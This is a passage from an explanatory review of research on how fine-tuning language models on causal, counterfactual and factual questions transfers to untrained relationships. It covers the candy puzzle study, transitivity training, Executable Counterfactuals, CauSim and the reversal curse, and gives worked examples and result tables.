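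Each context therefore belongs to one of three classes: necessary, not necessary, or not applicable. The *necessity inconsistency rate* is the share of contexts for which the model's two answers imply the wrong class. The *sufficiency inconsistency rate* is the same measure for contexts where neither cause nor effect occurred, and the question is whether the cause would have produced the effect. Two other rates cover contexts where only the cause or only the effect occurred. The *average inconsistency rate* is the mean of all four.

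Earlier work by two members of the team had used the overall *probability of necessity*, the share of cases with both cause and effect in which the cause was necessary. For Anna and Dave we can calculate it directly:

- Dave is happy, given that Anna is: 1 − (5/12 × 9/12) = 11/16
- Dave is happy only because of Anna and Bill, given that Anna is happy: 7/12 × 9/12 = 7/16
- Probability of necessity: 7/16 ÷ 11/16 = 7/11, or about 64%

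A model could match this figure exactly and still be wrong about many contexts, if it classified Anna's happiness as necessary too often in some and too rarely in others. Such errors do not cancel out in the inconsistency rates.

They don't treat the two kinds of question equally, though. If the factual answer is right and the counterfactual answer is wrong, one of the four classifications is wrong. If the factual answer is wrong, two of them are wrong, whatever the counterfactual answer. It follows that:

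average inconsistency = ½ × P(factual wrong) + ¼ × P(factual right, counterfactual wrong)

So a factual mistake counts twice as much as a counterfactual mistake that follows a correct factual answer. This is a drawback in a measure of counterfactual reasoning, and it affects some of the results below.

### Three training methods

For SFT, Llama 3 8B wrote an answer to each question starting from the correct "Yes" or "No", and Phi-3 mini learned to reproduce it. For DPO, Phi-3 mini answered each question ten times, and training favoured its correct answers over its incorrect ones. A question produced no training pairs if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong.

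The third method, *causal consistency feedback*, also uses DPO but scores two answers together. In one dialogue, the model answers a factual question and then a counterfactual question about the same context. The dialogue's score is the number of correct classifications out of four, and training favours dialogues with higher scores. Two correct answers score 4, a correct factual answer with a wrong counterfactual one scores 3, and any dialogue with a wrong factual answer scores 2.

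For comparison, the researchers also trained some versions on factual questions alone. On the candy puzzle they trained others on counterfactual questions alone.

### Results on the candy puzzle

The in-domain test used the relationship Anna→Dave for both training and testing. Training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that kind but did not improve the sufficiency inconsistency rate. SFT on both kinds improved factual answers and sufficiency but did not reduce counterfactual errors. DPO on both kinds reduced both error rates and improved sufficiency somewhat. Consistency feedback substantially improved all three measures. Every version had the same number of question-answer examples here, so the advantage of mixing the two kinds wasn't just due to more data.

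Hüyük and colleagues write that they concentrate on sufficiency because the cause in this puzzle is more sufficient than necessary. By their own definitions, this seems wrong for Anna→Dave. If Anna and Dave are both unhappy, making Anna happy would make Dave happy whenever Bill is happy, which is 7/12 of the time. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 58%, while the probability of necessity is 64%. Their description fits the three-guest chain, in which Anna's happiness always makes Bill happy.

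The tests on untrained relationships covered all four kinds of transfer, and their results depended heavily on the kind:

- Under common-cause and common-effect transfer, none of the methods improved the sufficiency rate. The necessity rate did improve, especially under common-effect transfer.
- Inductive transfer worked best.
- Deductive transfer also worked when Anna affected Cory only through Bill, though less well than inductive transfer. The cause-based version did slightly better on sufficiency and the effect-based version on necessity.
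- When Anna also affected Cory directly, no method clearly improved on the untrained model in cause-based deduction. The necessity rate got better and the sufficiency rate got worse. Effect-based deduction still worked to some extent.

The necessity rate can improve even if counterfactual answers don't. Suppose Bill is happy and Dave isn't. If the model correctly answers that Dave is unhappy, necessity doesn't apply, so a wrong counterfactual answer can't affect the classification. Hüyük and colleagues use this to explain why common-effect transfer, which reuses the factual question from training, helped necessity more than sufficiency.

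### Results on the applied problems

For the applied problems, the researchers divided each average error rate by that of the untrained model and then averaged across problems. A score of 1 means no change, 0.5 means half as many errors, and anything above 1 means that training increased errors. The table covers the three methods whose training data included both kinds of question.

| Test | Number of tests | SFT | DPO | Consistency feedback |
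|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Common-cause | 2 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| Common-effect | 2 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Inductive | 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Deductive, cause-based | 2 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Deductive, effect-based | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

All three methods roughly halved the errors in-domain. Much of this gain appears to carry over to common-effect, inductive and cause-based deductive transfer. Performance improved little on effect-based deduction and got worse on common-cause transfer. Consistency feedback did best on the candy puzzle in-domain, but in transfer it had the lowest error of the three methods only on the two kinds of deduction.

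The ratio of 0.90 in the last row differs slightly from the detailed results. The row is based on a single test, for which the detailed results give error rates of 50.68% before SFT and 47.57% afterwards, a ratio of 0.94.

### The breast cancer case

The table gives the healthcare results behind these averages as error rates in percent. The untrained model is the same throughout.

| Training and test | SFT, factual | SFT, counterfactual | Consistency feedback, factual | Consistency feedback, counterfactual |
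|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.57 | 28.93 | 23.57 | 28.93 |
| In-domain | 1.64 | 0.08 | 9.55 | 5.16 |
| Common-effect | 1.45 | 20.43 | 2.17 | 22.78 |
| Deductive, cause-based | 1.32 | 22.37 | 5.05 | 25.17 |
| Common-cause | 25.99 | 38.14 | 80.18 | 72.85 |

The in-domain result alone would have overstated how well the model had learned to work out how a change in a patient's condition affects her treatment. After SFT, it made almost no counterfactual mistakes in-domain, but it got a fifth of the counterfactual questions wrong when training had covered a different cause of the same treatment. Its factual answers were just as good as before.

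The error rate fell from 28.93% to 20.43%, but the counterfactual demonstrations contributed little to this improvement, since SFT on factual questions alone brought it to 20.87% on the same test. Training on counterfactual questions about one cause therefore made almost no difference to the error rate on counterfactual questions about another.

The remaining mistakes also look systematic. Under common-effect and cause-based deductive transfer, one of the four inconsistency rates was between 19.6% and 20.5% for all three methods, while the other three stayed below 7%. That same rate was also about 20% after SFT on factual questions alone. The models may have ignored the counterfactual assumption and repeated their factual answers, which would make them fail on the same contexts every time, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

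Common-cause transfer was much worse. SFT raised the counterfactual error rate from 28.93% to 38.14%, and consistency feedback raised it to 72.85%. The consistency-feedback model also had a factual error rate of 80%. Random guessing between the two possible answers would give an error rate of 50%, so the model's errors were systematic rather than random.

The likely reason, which Hüyük and colleagues don't discuss, is that the problem has only two effects to ask about, surgery and therapy, and they are almost exact opposites. The only patients who receive neither treatment belong to two of the four types and have a small tumour with lymph node involvement. They make up about 2.6% of patients under the distributions used in the simulation. Every other patient receives exactly one of the two treatments. A model that learned which patients get one treatment and then gave the same answers about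 the other would be wrong on about 97% of factual questions. Using Dave's candies to answer questions about Cory is the same kind of mistake, but it leads to far fewer errors because Dave and Cory are often happy together.

Under common-cause transfer, consistency feedback raised the average error rate much less on the power-line problem, from 21.75% to 24.96%. The score of 2.04 in the summary table therefore comes mostly from the healthcare problem, and probably reflects the choice of effects as much as common-cause transfer in general. The finding that common-cause transfer failed to help is better supported, since SFT raised the average error rate on both problems.

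### What the averages hide

The next table splits the summary scores for SFT into their factual and counterfactual parts. Each score is the error rate divided by that of the untrained model, averaged over the same tests as before. The table also shows whether the training data included the factual question used in the test.

| Test | Same factual question in training? | Factual error | Counterfactual error |
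|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Yes | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Common-effect | Yes | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Inductive | Yes | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Deductive, cause-based | Yes | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Common-cause | No | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| Deductive, effect-based | No | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Inductive training includes B→C and cause-based deductive training includes A→C, so both train the model to answer whether C occurs. The effect-based test requires the model to answer whether B occurs, which it has not been trained to do.

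So the three kinds of transfer that seemed to succeed are the ones in which half of the test questions were in effect in-domain. Hüyük and colleagues make this point about common-effect transfer and one version of the deductive puzzle, but it also applies to inductive transfer. On the counterfactual half, SFT cut errors by 56% in-domain but by only 11% to 16% in these three kinds of transfer.

The power-line problem under common-effect transfer is the clearest case of averages hiding how little the counterfactual answers improved. SFT cut the factual error rate from 16.39% to 0.95%, but the counterfactual error rate fell only from 27.10% to 26.41%. The average error rate still fell by more than a third, from 21.75% to 13.68%. The average inconsistency rate fell proportionally more, from 14.47% to 7.04%, because it gives factual mistakes extra weight.

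A related problem appears in Carla's download, where one test asks whether doubling the file size would make the download take longer than 120 minutes. Inductive training with SFT lowered the average error rate on this test from 36.84% to 25.70%, but the counterfactual error rate rose slightly, from 26.32% to 27.13%. Given the range of file sizes, the answer to the counterfactual question is yes about 79% of the time, so a model that always answered "yes" would have made fewer counterfactual errors than the fine-tuned one.

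There is some evidence of real counterfactual transfer. In the test of inductive transfer on the power-line problem, SFT on both factual and counterfactual questions lowered the counterfactual error rate from 27.10% to 20.25%, while SFT on factual questions alone raised it to 31.10%. In this test, then, the counterfactual demonstrations helped with a relationship they didn't cover. The improvement was about a third as large as in-domain, where the error rate fell to 6.43%.

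### Does induction transfer better than deduction?

In their introduction, Hüyük and colleagues write that fine-tuning for reasoning generalises "much more effectively in an inductive mode rather than a deductive mode". The candy puzzle supports this, but the applied problems hardly do, at least for cause-based deduction. With SFT, induction scored 0.60 and cause-based deduction 0.61 (lower is better). With DPO, both scored 0.58. With consistency feedback, deduction did better than induction, scoring 0.57 against 0.69.

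These scores also come from different questions. The inductive tests used the power line problem and one question about Carla, while the cause-based tests used the healthcare problem and another question about Carla. With two tests of each kind, differences in how hard the problems were could easily outweigh any difference between induction and deduction.

Effect-based deduction does look weaker, but it was tested on only one relationship in one problem, whether doubling the file size would cause a restart. Even in-domain, SFT lowered the average error rate on this relationship only from 50.68% to 38.71%. Good transfer would be surprising when the model couldn't learn the relationship from direct demonstrations. DPO learned it well in-domain, with an error rate of 11.99%, but had an error rate of 50.59% when it had to transfer from the other two relationships in the problem, so its failure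 does seem to be one of transfer.

### Limits of the evidence

The researchers fine-tuned only Phi-3 mini, a small model from 2024. It misread some rules when it tried to write equations, which suggests that some of its failures may have come from poor comprehension. A larger model might extract the conditions reliably and have only the counterfactual step left to learn. We can't tell from this experiment how the results would change with model size.

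The request for concise answers is at least as important. It gave the model little chance to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the SFT answers it learned to copy began with "Yes" or "No". Hüyük and colleagues left out chain-of-thought prompting because they see it as a separate technique that developers could combine with fine-tuning. That seems fair, but a model that first wrote down whose happiness the question assumed and then checked each condition might transfer quite differently from one that had to answer at once.

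In the applied problems, every method used the same number of contexts, so a model trained on both kinds of question had twice as many question-answer examples as one trained on factual questions alone. This difference also complicates the comparison between kinds of training data. The researchers defend fixing the number of contexts because a hospital has a fixed number of patients and can ask several questions about each.

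They also reran the factual-only versions with twice as many contexts, which made the number of examples equal. SFT on both factual and counterfactual questions kept its advantage over SFT on factual questions alone in-domain (0.42 against 0.74) and under inductive transfer (0.60 against 0.72). Under cause-based deduction, the advantage almost disappeared for SFT (0.61 against 0.62) and reversed for DPO (0.58 against 0.43). The comparison still isn't perfectly matched, because the extra contexts may have helped the factual-only versions. The results support using counterfactual examples strongly in-domain but much less consistently for transfer.

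The applied results include only nine transfer tests, spread over five rows of the summary table. Repeating each experiment five times measures how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary across other problems. A single problem can strongly affect an average, as in the healthcare case, where one pair of opposite effects pushed it above 2.

The power-line problem also has a flaw in its answer key. According to the text, a line-to-ground fault occurs when exactly two measurements are close to zero, but the equations that determine the correct answers also count contexts where all three are. A model that followed the text would be marked wrong in those contexts. The paper doesn't report how common they are, but the low error rates after in-domain training suggest either that they are rare or that the model learned the answer key's rule.

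All three methods train on answers generated before training, either by Llama 3 8B or by Phi-3 mini. The experiment did not include RLVR, where the model's attempts change as it learns. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) later compared reinforcement learning with SFT on causal questions built from code.

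## Later experiments on untrained causal questions

Other researchers have trained models on narrow sets of causal questions, and some found much better transfer than Hüyük and colleagues did.

### Learning one causal rule from short chains

One of the most encouraging experiments came shortly before the candy study. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Each training example states some causal links and asks whether one variable causes another, such as "P causes Q and Q causes R. Does P cause R?" The model learns to answer yes or no.

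They trained a model with 67 million weights on about 175,000 of these examples, all with three to six variables. The model had no pretraining, so we know exactly what it had seen before the test, which is rarely possible with a fine-tuned language model. The tests used longer chains, longer variable names, sentences in shuffled order, reversed arrows, and graphs with branching and merging paths.

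The researchers compared training sets of about the same size. One contained only forward chains, in which each variable causes the next one mentioned. Another had 132,000 forward chains and 42,000 chains with some arrows reversed at random, such as "P causes Q. R causes Q." The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing would score 50. The combined test shuffles the sentences and reverses some arrows, and its largest graphs have nine variables.

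| Test | Trained on forward chains only | Trained on forward and partly reversed chains | GPT-4, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, 3 variables | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| Combined, 6 variables | 65 | 86 | 85 |
| Combined, 9 variables | 61 | 76 | 90 |
| Branching, 5 variables | 72 | 88 | 95 |
| Branching, 12 variables | 62 | 68 | 86 |

A very small model trained only on short chains got 68% on branching graphs twice as large as any in its training data. But its accuracy falls steadily as the graphs get larger. Following the arrows one at a time would give the right answer at every size, so the model has probably learned something less reliable.

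### Which features of the data made transfer possible

The forward-chain model could handle longer forward chains but did much worse once arrows changed direction. Relying on word order would explain this. In a forward chain, P causes R exactly when P comes before R in the text, so a model can answer every training question by checking which comes first. This works on a chain of any length, so success on longer chains is no evidence against the shortcut. But it fails on "P causes Q. R causes Q," where P comes before R but doesn't cause it.

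This shortcut gives the correct answer on all of the forward-chain model's training data, while the partly reversed chains contain many counterexamples to it. Nobody has shown that the forward-chain model used it. The fixed rule for Anna→Dave relies on the same kind of regularity. Vashishtha and colleagues removed the regularity behind the forward-chain shortcut from the training data by reversing some arrows, and transfer improved.

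The names probably matter too. Every variable had a random name of one to three characters, so the model couldn't learn that particular names tend to be causes. Without random names, models can fail when the variables are relabelled. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports this failure in models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, a benchmark that asks which causal claims follow from a set of correlations, even though they scored highly on new questions from the same source.

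The rule may also be unusually easy to extend, because a chain of nine variables needs the same step as a chain of three, repeated more times. Bill→Dave, by contrast, needs a condition that training on Anna→Dave never required. With the same training data, accuracy at nine variables in the combined test also ranged from 64% to 76% depending on how word positions were encoded.

One of the mixed training sets contained about 12,000 completely reversed chains, although the researchers describe such chains as absent from training. These arose when every arrow in a chain happened to be flipped. At the same rate, the mixed set in the table would contain about 7,000. The 94% that one version of the model scored on reversed chains of six variables is therefore closer to an in-domain result.

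### From the artificial rule to existing benchmarks

Vashishtha and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, on transitivity and a second rule called d-separation, which determines when knowing some variables makes two others independent. For example, if rain affects skidding only by making the road wet, once we know whether the road is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict skidding. On branching graphs, training on d-separation raised accuracy from about chance to 80% with five variables and 67% with twelve.

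The transfer to benchmarks written by other people is harder to judge. On d-separation questions from the CLEAR benchmark, accuracy rose from 33% to 50% for multiple-choice questions, although the training answers were all yes or no. For yes/no questions, the paper's introduction gives a rise from 30% to 70%, but its results table gives 60% to 70%. The percentages in the table are all consistent with a test of 30 questions of each type. If so, the rise from 60% to 70% amounts to three more correct answers.

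On Corr2Cause, training on transitivity raised the F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the true claims and most of the claims it accepts are true. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 15% or 16% of the claims are true, so a model that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of about 0.27. GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than that, and the fine-tuned model scored about 0.10 higher.

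Training on d-separation brought the score only to 0.20. Transitivity may be more useful for this benchmark, as the researchers suggest, but the transitivity training also used 300,000 examples, compared with 175,000 for d-separation.

### Questions with a hidden circumstance

*Executable Counterfactuals* replaces yes/no questions with short computer programs. Each program takes an input x and uses a hidden number r. The model receives the code, one input and the resulting output, and must work out what a different input would have produced with the same r.

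In one of the programs, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is greater than 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose x = 20 gave an output of 23. What would x = 10 have given?

1. **Abduction:** r × 20 can't be 23, so the program must have added, and r = 3.
2. **Intervention:** change x to 10 and keep r at 3.
3. **Prediction:** since 10 is not above 15, the output is 3 − 10 = −7.

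Many of the programs return only a remainder, so several values of r can fit the observed output. The model then has to give every possible answer, and an exact match requires the whole set.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on programs made of simple if-else conditions. In-domain tests used new programs of this type. The other tests had longer nesting, three hidden numbers, while-loops (which repeat a calculation until a condition fails), or no code. SFT trained the models to copy step-by-step solutions from a larger reasoning model, while RLVR rewarded only exact matches. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for the smallest and largest models.

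| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B SFT | 1.5B RLVR | 7B before | 7B SFT | 7B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-else (in-domain) | 5.3 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer nesting | 12.8 | 32.0 | 39.6 | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 7.4 | 20.7 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While-loops | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

With SFT, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered more than twice as many in-domain questions correctly as with RLVR, but it did worse on all three kinds of unfamiliar program. Choosing between the two methods by in-domain score would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for every other test.

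The abstract's claim that SFT lowers accuracy outside the training domain is too strong for the code tests. SFT improved results on longer nesting and on three hidden numbers at every model size. Its accuracy losses on while-loops were about one percentage point or less, and almost every answer was wrong before and after training. The word problems are better evidence of harm, since SFT mostly reduced accuracy on them while RLVR improved it at all three sizes.

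In one of these problems, an office orders lunch trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the question is what eleven would have cost. The discounted food for six trays comes to $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost $643.28 for the food and $5.50 in fees, or $648.78 in total.

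An easier method avoids working out the fee. Every charge is per tray, so dividing $353.88 by six and multiplying by eleven gives the same answer. If the hidden charge had been a flat $3 for the whole order, eleven trays would have cost $646.28, and scaling would have given the wrong total. The dataset includes flat charges too, but success on per-tray problems doesn't show that a model can infer a hidden circumstance.

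To see how the models' reasoning had changed, the researchers had another language model rate the written solutions for planning and accurate calculation. The SFT models' planning got much worse on unfamiliar problems, where they tried every possible value of r or assumed one. The RLVR models usually kept the right plan but made mistakes in carrying it out, especially with while-loops. This suggests that RLVR had taught a method that transfers better than the while-loop scores alone would indicate.

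SFT and RLVR didn't get equal amounts of training. SFT went through about 5,500 questions twice, while RLVR ran for 1,500 steps with 16 questions per step and 24 attempts at each question, or 576,000 attempts in all. Some of RLVR's advantage could come from this extra training, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the method itself.

### Does the candy puzzle need counterfactual reasoning?

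*Executable Counterfactuals* also objects that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning use questions that state every circumstance. A model can answer such a question by calculating forwards from the changed condition, so the paper classes it as interventional, however it is worded.

They don't apply the objection to the candy puzzle, but it clearly fits, because every question gives all four amounts. We can work out whether Dave would be happy if Anna were unhappy without knowing whether he is happy now. We set Anna's state to "unhappy" and check Dave's own candies.

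A small change would make abduction necessary. Suppose Anna gets 7 candies, Bill gets 3, and we are told that Dave is happy but not how many candies he gets. We are then asked whether he would still be happy if Anna weren't. Bill is unhappy with 3 candies, so Dave must be happy because he has at least 10 of his own, and he would still be happy if Anna weren't. Without knowing that he is happy now, we could say only that he would have a one in four chance of being happy.

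Hidden circumstances seem to make questions harder. *Executable Counterfactuals* tested pairs of word problems that differed only in whether they revealed the hidden charge. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60.4% with the charge revealed and 39.0% with it hidden. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 93.1% and 68.6%, respectively.

The objection means that even a perfect score on the candy puzzle wouldn't show that a model can work backwards from an outcome to its hidden causes. It also weakens the idea that the puzzle's factual questions test recall and its counterfactual questions test reasoning, because both need only a forward calculation from stated rules.

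The findings about transfer hold whatever we call the question, since training on Anna→Dave either helps with Bill→Dave or it doesn't. If anything, the failures look worse, because the models failed to carry over a fairly easy calculation. Hüyük and colleagues' division of transfer into four kinds doesn't depend on the label either, and one could apply it to puzzles with hidden amounts.

### Training on one level of causal question

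Lu and colleagues tested transfer between kinds of question on artificial causal graphs with ten variables. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the prompt gives the probabilities that connect it to its causes. Besides interventional and counterfactual questions, they used *associational* ones, which are about what we can infer about one variable from observing another. In the shop with free delivery, an associational question would be how likely a buyer is to be a member, given that delivery was free.

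They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights on 8,000 questions from one level and tested them on all three levels. The training and test graphs were different. Answers were probabilities that had to be correct to within about 0.01, so guessing rarely helped. For the main results, they removed test questions in which the observation or intervention made no measurable difference to the answer. The table shows percent accuracy on the levels each model wasn't trained on.

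| Trained on → tested on | 3B RLVR | 3B SFT | 7B RLVR | 7B SFT | 32B RLVR | 32B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associational → interventional | 43.8 | 37.1 | 87.5 | 60.7 | 97.5 | 68.4 |
| Counterfactual → interventional | 41.9 | 54.3 | 86.3 | 60.1 | 96.4 | 70.2 |
| Interventional → associational | 24.3 | 25.7 | 39.7 | 34.7 | 74.1 | 46.0 |
| Counterfactual → associational | 20.9 | 15.7 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 74.1 | 39.6 |

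RLVR did better than SFT in every row for models with at least 7 billion weights. Some of the transfer was almost complete. The 7-billion-weight model got 87.5% of interventional questions right after training on associational questions, compared with 90.4% after training on interventional questions directly.

The levels share much of the same calculation. Most questions require the model to average over variables whose values it doesn't know. In one problem, v5 is 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51. The probability that v1 is 0 is 0.83 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, so the overall probability is 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51, or about 0.52. Lu and colleagues found that RLVR made the larger models more likely to do this averaging in small steps and less likely to misuse the rules of probability, which is useful at any level.

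Counterfactual questions were the exception. Every model got less than 20% of them right, whichever level it had trained on. Lu and colleagues' intended method makes two copies of the graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, but no model tried this in the solutions they read. Explaining the method in the prompt didn't help much.

Counterfactual training worked surprisingly well for interventional questions. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 13.6% of the filtered counterfactual questions correctly, but it improved from 51.0% to 86.3% on interventional ones. The questions that the filter removed probably explain this. The filter kept only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions, and the same model scored 66.2% on the full set. If the training questions were similar, most of the reward came from problems that the model could solve by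 ordinary averaging, without any counterfactual step.

RLVR had a different effect on the 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model attempted some averaging in almost two thirds of a sample of interventional questions, usually with errors. After RLVR, it skipped the calculation in 80% of them and stated an answer directly. Its scores rose only on easy problems. With associational training, for example, accuracy rose from 24% to 77% on the easiest interventional questions but slipped from 10% to 9% on medium ones. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that sometimes produces correct answers, and here that behavior was apparently guessing on easy questions.

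### Separating reinforcement learning from written reasoning

In the last table, only the RLVR models reasoned in writing before they answered, and this was a large advantage even without fine-tuning. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model got 89.4% of interventional questions right when it reasoned first. The model that answered directly got only 69.8% right, even after SFT on interventional questions.

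Lu and colleagues ran another experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model to separate the effect of written reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. They had the untrained model write 32 solutions to each training question, kept those with a correct final answer, and used them for SFT. The resulting model reasoned in writing but had no reinforcement learning. The table compares the accuracy of the three versions in percent.

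| Trained on → tested on | RLVR | SFT with written reasoning | SFT with direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional → interventional | 90.4 | 75.8 | 58.2 |
| Associational → associational | 57.4 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Associational → interventional | 87.5 | 70.2 | 60.7 |
| Counterfactual → interventional | 86.3 | 75.8 | 60.1 |
| Interventional → associational | 39.7 | 42.1 | 34.7 |
| Counterfactual → associational | 40.9 | 31.0 | 24.0 |

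Written reasoning improved SFT in all four transfer tests. It closed between 35% and 60% of the gap to RLVR in three of them and put SFT slightly ahead in the fourth. A good part of RLVR's apparent advantage therefore came from writing out the steps.

The rest of the gap may have causes other than reinforcement learning itself. Hard questions for which all 32 solutions were wrong contributed nothing to SFT, while RLVR could retry them as the model improved. RLVR training also included about 1.9 million attempts at questions, compared with 256,000 solutions sampled for SFT. Lu and colleagues credit both the written reasoning and RLVR's training on the model's current attempts. That seems reasonable, but they ran this check at only one model size.

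SFT on associational questions improved performance on interventional questions more than RLVR did, relative to each model's own starting point. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model got 14.3% of interventional questions right when it had to answer directly, and SFT raised this to 60.7%. RLVR started from 51.0% and gained less. Most of the SFT gain came from the easiest questions, where the model can often read the answer almost straight from a table of probabilities. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT teaches nothing that transfers.

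SFT with written reasoning also had better effects here than in the program experiment, where it mostly hurt performance on word problems. This might be because the models in that experiment copied another model's reasoning, while here the model learned from its own, but the tests were too different for us to tell. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement in favour of RLVR isn't fully independent. The wider dispute over SFT and reinforcement learning draws on many fields besides causal questions.

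### Related work from 2026

No one seems to have directly repeated the tests of the four kinds of transfer with a larger model or with RLVR. The closest work from 2026 covers related questions but divides the tests differently.

In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models separately on deduction, induction and abduction, then tested each model on the other two. Deduction transferred best and abduction worst. Hüyük and colleagues reported better transfer for induction than for deduction, but the two papers use these terms for different tasks, so the findings don't contradict each other. In Cao, Tan and colleagues' study, the deduction task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and the induction task is to continue a sequence of numbers, neither of which involves recovering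 a missing causal link.

The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the worked solutions. When one of the trained models, Qwen3-8B, learned from solutions by a Llama model that was weak at these tasks, its accuracy fell in 43 of 48 comparisons. With solutions from a stronger Qwen model, its deduction score reached 92%, above the 82% scored by the model that wrote the solutions. On more realistic reasoning problems, the best averages for deduction, induction and abduction training were within two percentage points of one another for both trained models, so their ranking is much less certain there.

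*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) extended the idea of training on artificial causal systems. Language models wrote each system as a program, adding one variable at a time, and running the program gives the correct answer to any question about the system. The variables have meaningless four-letter names. For most kinds of question, the trained model has to predict every variable in the system, so a lucky guess is much less likely than on a yes/no puzzle.

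Training on these programs improved causal reasoning about medical content that the model hadn't trained on, and about systems described in ordinary language instead of code. Adding ordinary-language descriptions of the meaningless systems to the training helped further. The training also improved results on benchmarks that other researchers had built. Because the systems are meaningless, like the random names in the transitivity experiment, a model can't rely on what it already knows about particular causes and has to use the rules it is given.

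Astorga and colleagues also tested turning a description into equations, the step where Phi-3 mini had trouble in the candy study. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a medical scale for stroke severity and asked it to write the scale's rules as a program. It succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts when it wrote the whole program at once, and in 52 when it added one variable at a time.

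## Facts taught in one form and asked in another

In most of the causal tests, the question states the rules and the model only has to apply them. In another group of experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts, then ask questions that don't repeat those facts. The answers follow from the facts, but no training sentence states them. The model has to recall the facts from its weights and draw the inference, and it can fail at either step.

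### The reversal curse

In the best-known failure of this kind, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence descriptions of fictional people. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so pretraining couldn't have supplied the answers.

For 30 of the people, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights.

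| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is partly due to scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The questions used new wording, so the model had learned more than the exact sentences. But when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model gave "Daphne Barrington" no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Smaller GPT-3 models and a Llama model failed in the same way, and so did the smallest GPT-3 model when the researchers trained it on 40,000 documents.

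As a control, the researchers put the fact in the prompt and asked for it in the other order. GPT-3 scored 100% at almost every size without any fine-tuning on these people, so it could clearly reverse the sentence. But the control was very easy, because the prompt gave three worked examples and then a single relevant fact, and the model only had to copy the other half of that fact.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people and found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

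### When the question supplies the names

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on facts about the same invented people, then asked each question both in open-ended form and with four answer options, where guessing would score 25%. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Open-ended scores measure how many of the correct words the answer contains, and four-option scores are percent accuracy.

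| Order in training | Question | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 92–97 | 65–75 |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 0–4 | 65–78 |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 5–11 | 24–28 |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 85–94 | 22–31 |

On open-ended questions, the models reproduced the reversal curse. When given four options, they could use name-first facts in both directions but seemed unable to use description-first facts in either direction. For example, a model that could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly did no better than chance at picking the name from four options.

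Both results make sense if the models start from the names. Given a description and four names, a model can recall what it learned about each person and choose the one who matches. This works for name-first facts, because the model recalls them in the order it was trained on. It fails for description-first facts, because the model can't recall what Uriah Hawthorne composed when it starts from his name. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the question. One model, trained on the sentence about Hawthorne, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the symphony, and then chose Pendleton.

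Lin and colleagues take the success on name-first facts as evidence that models can grasp that "A is B" also means "B is A". But recalling four descriptions and comparing them doesn't require that much understanding. Their results are at least as important as a warning about test formats. A test with only open questions would suggest that the models could use name-first facts in only one direction, and a test with only multiple-choice questions would suggest that they had never learned the description-first facts.

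### Relation words and word order

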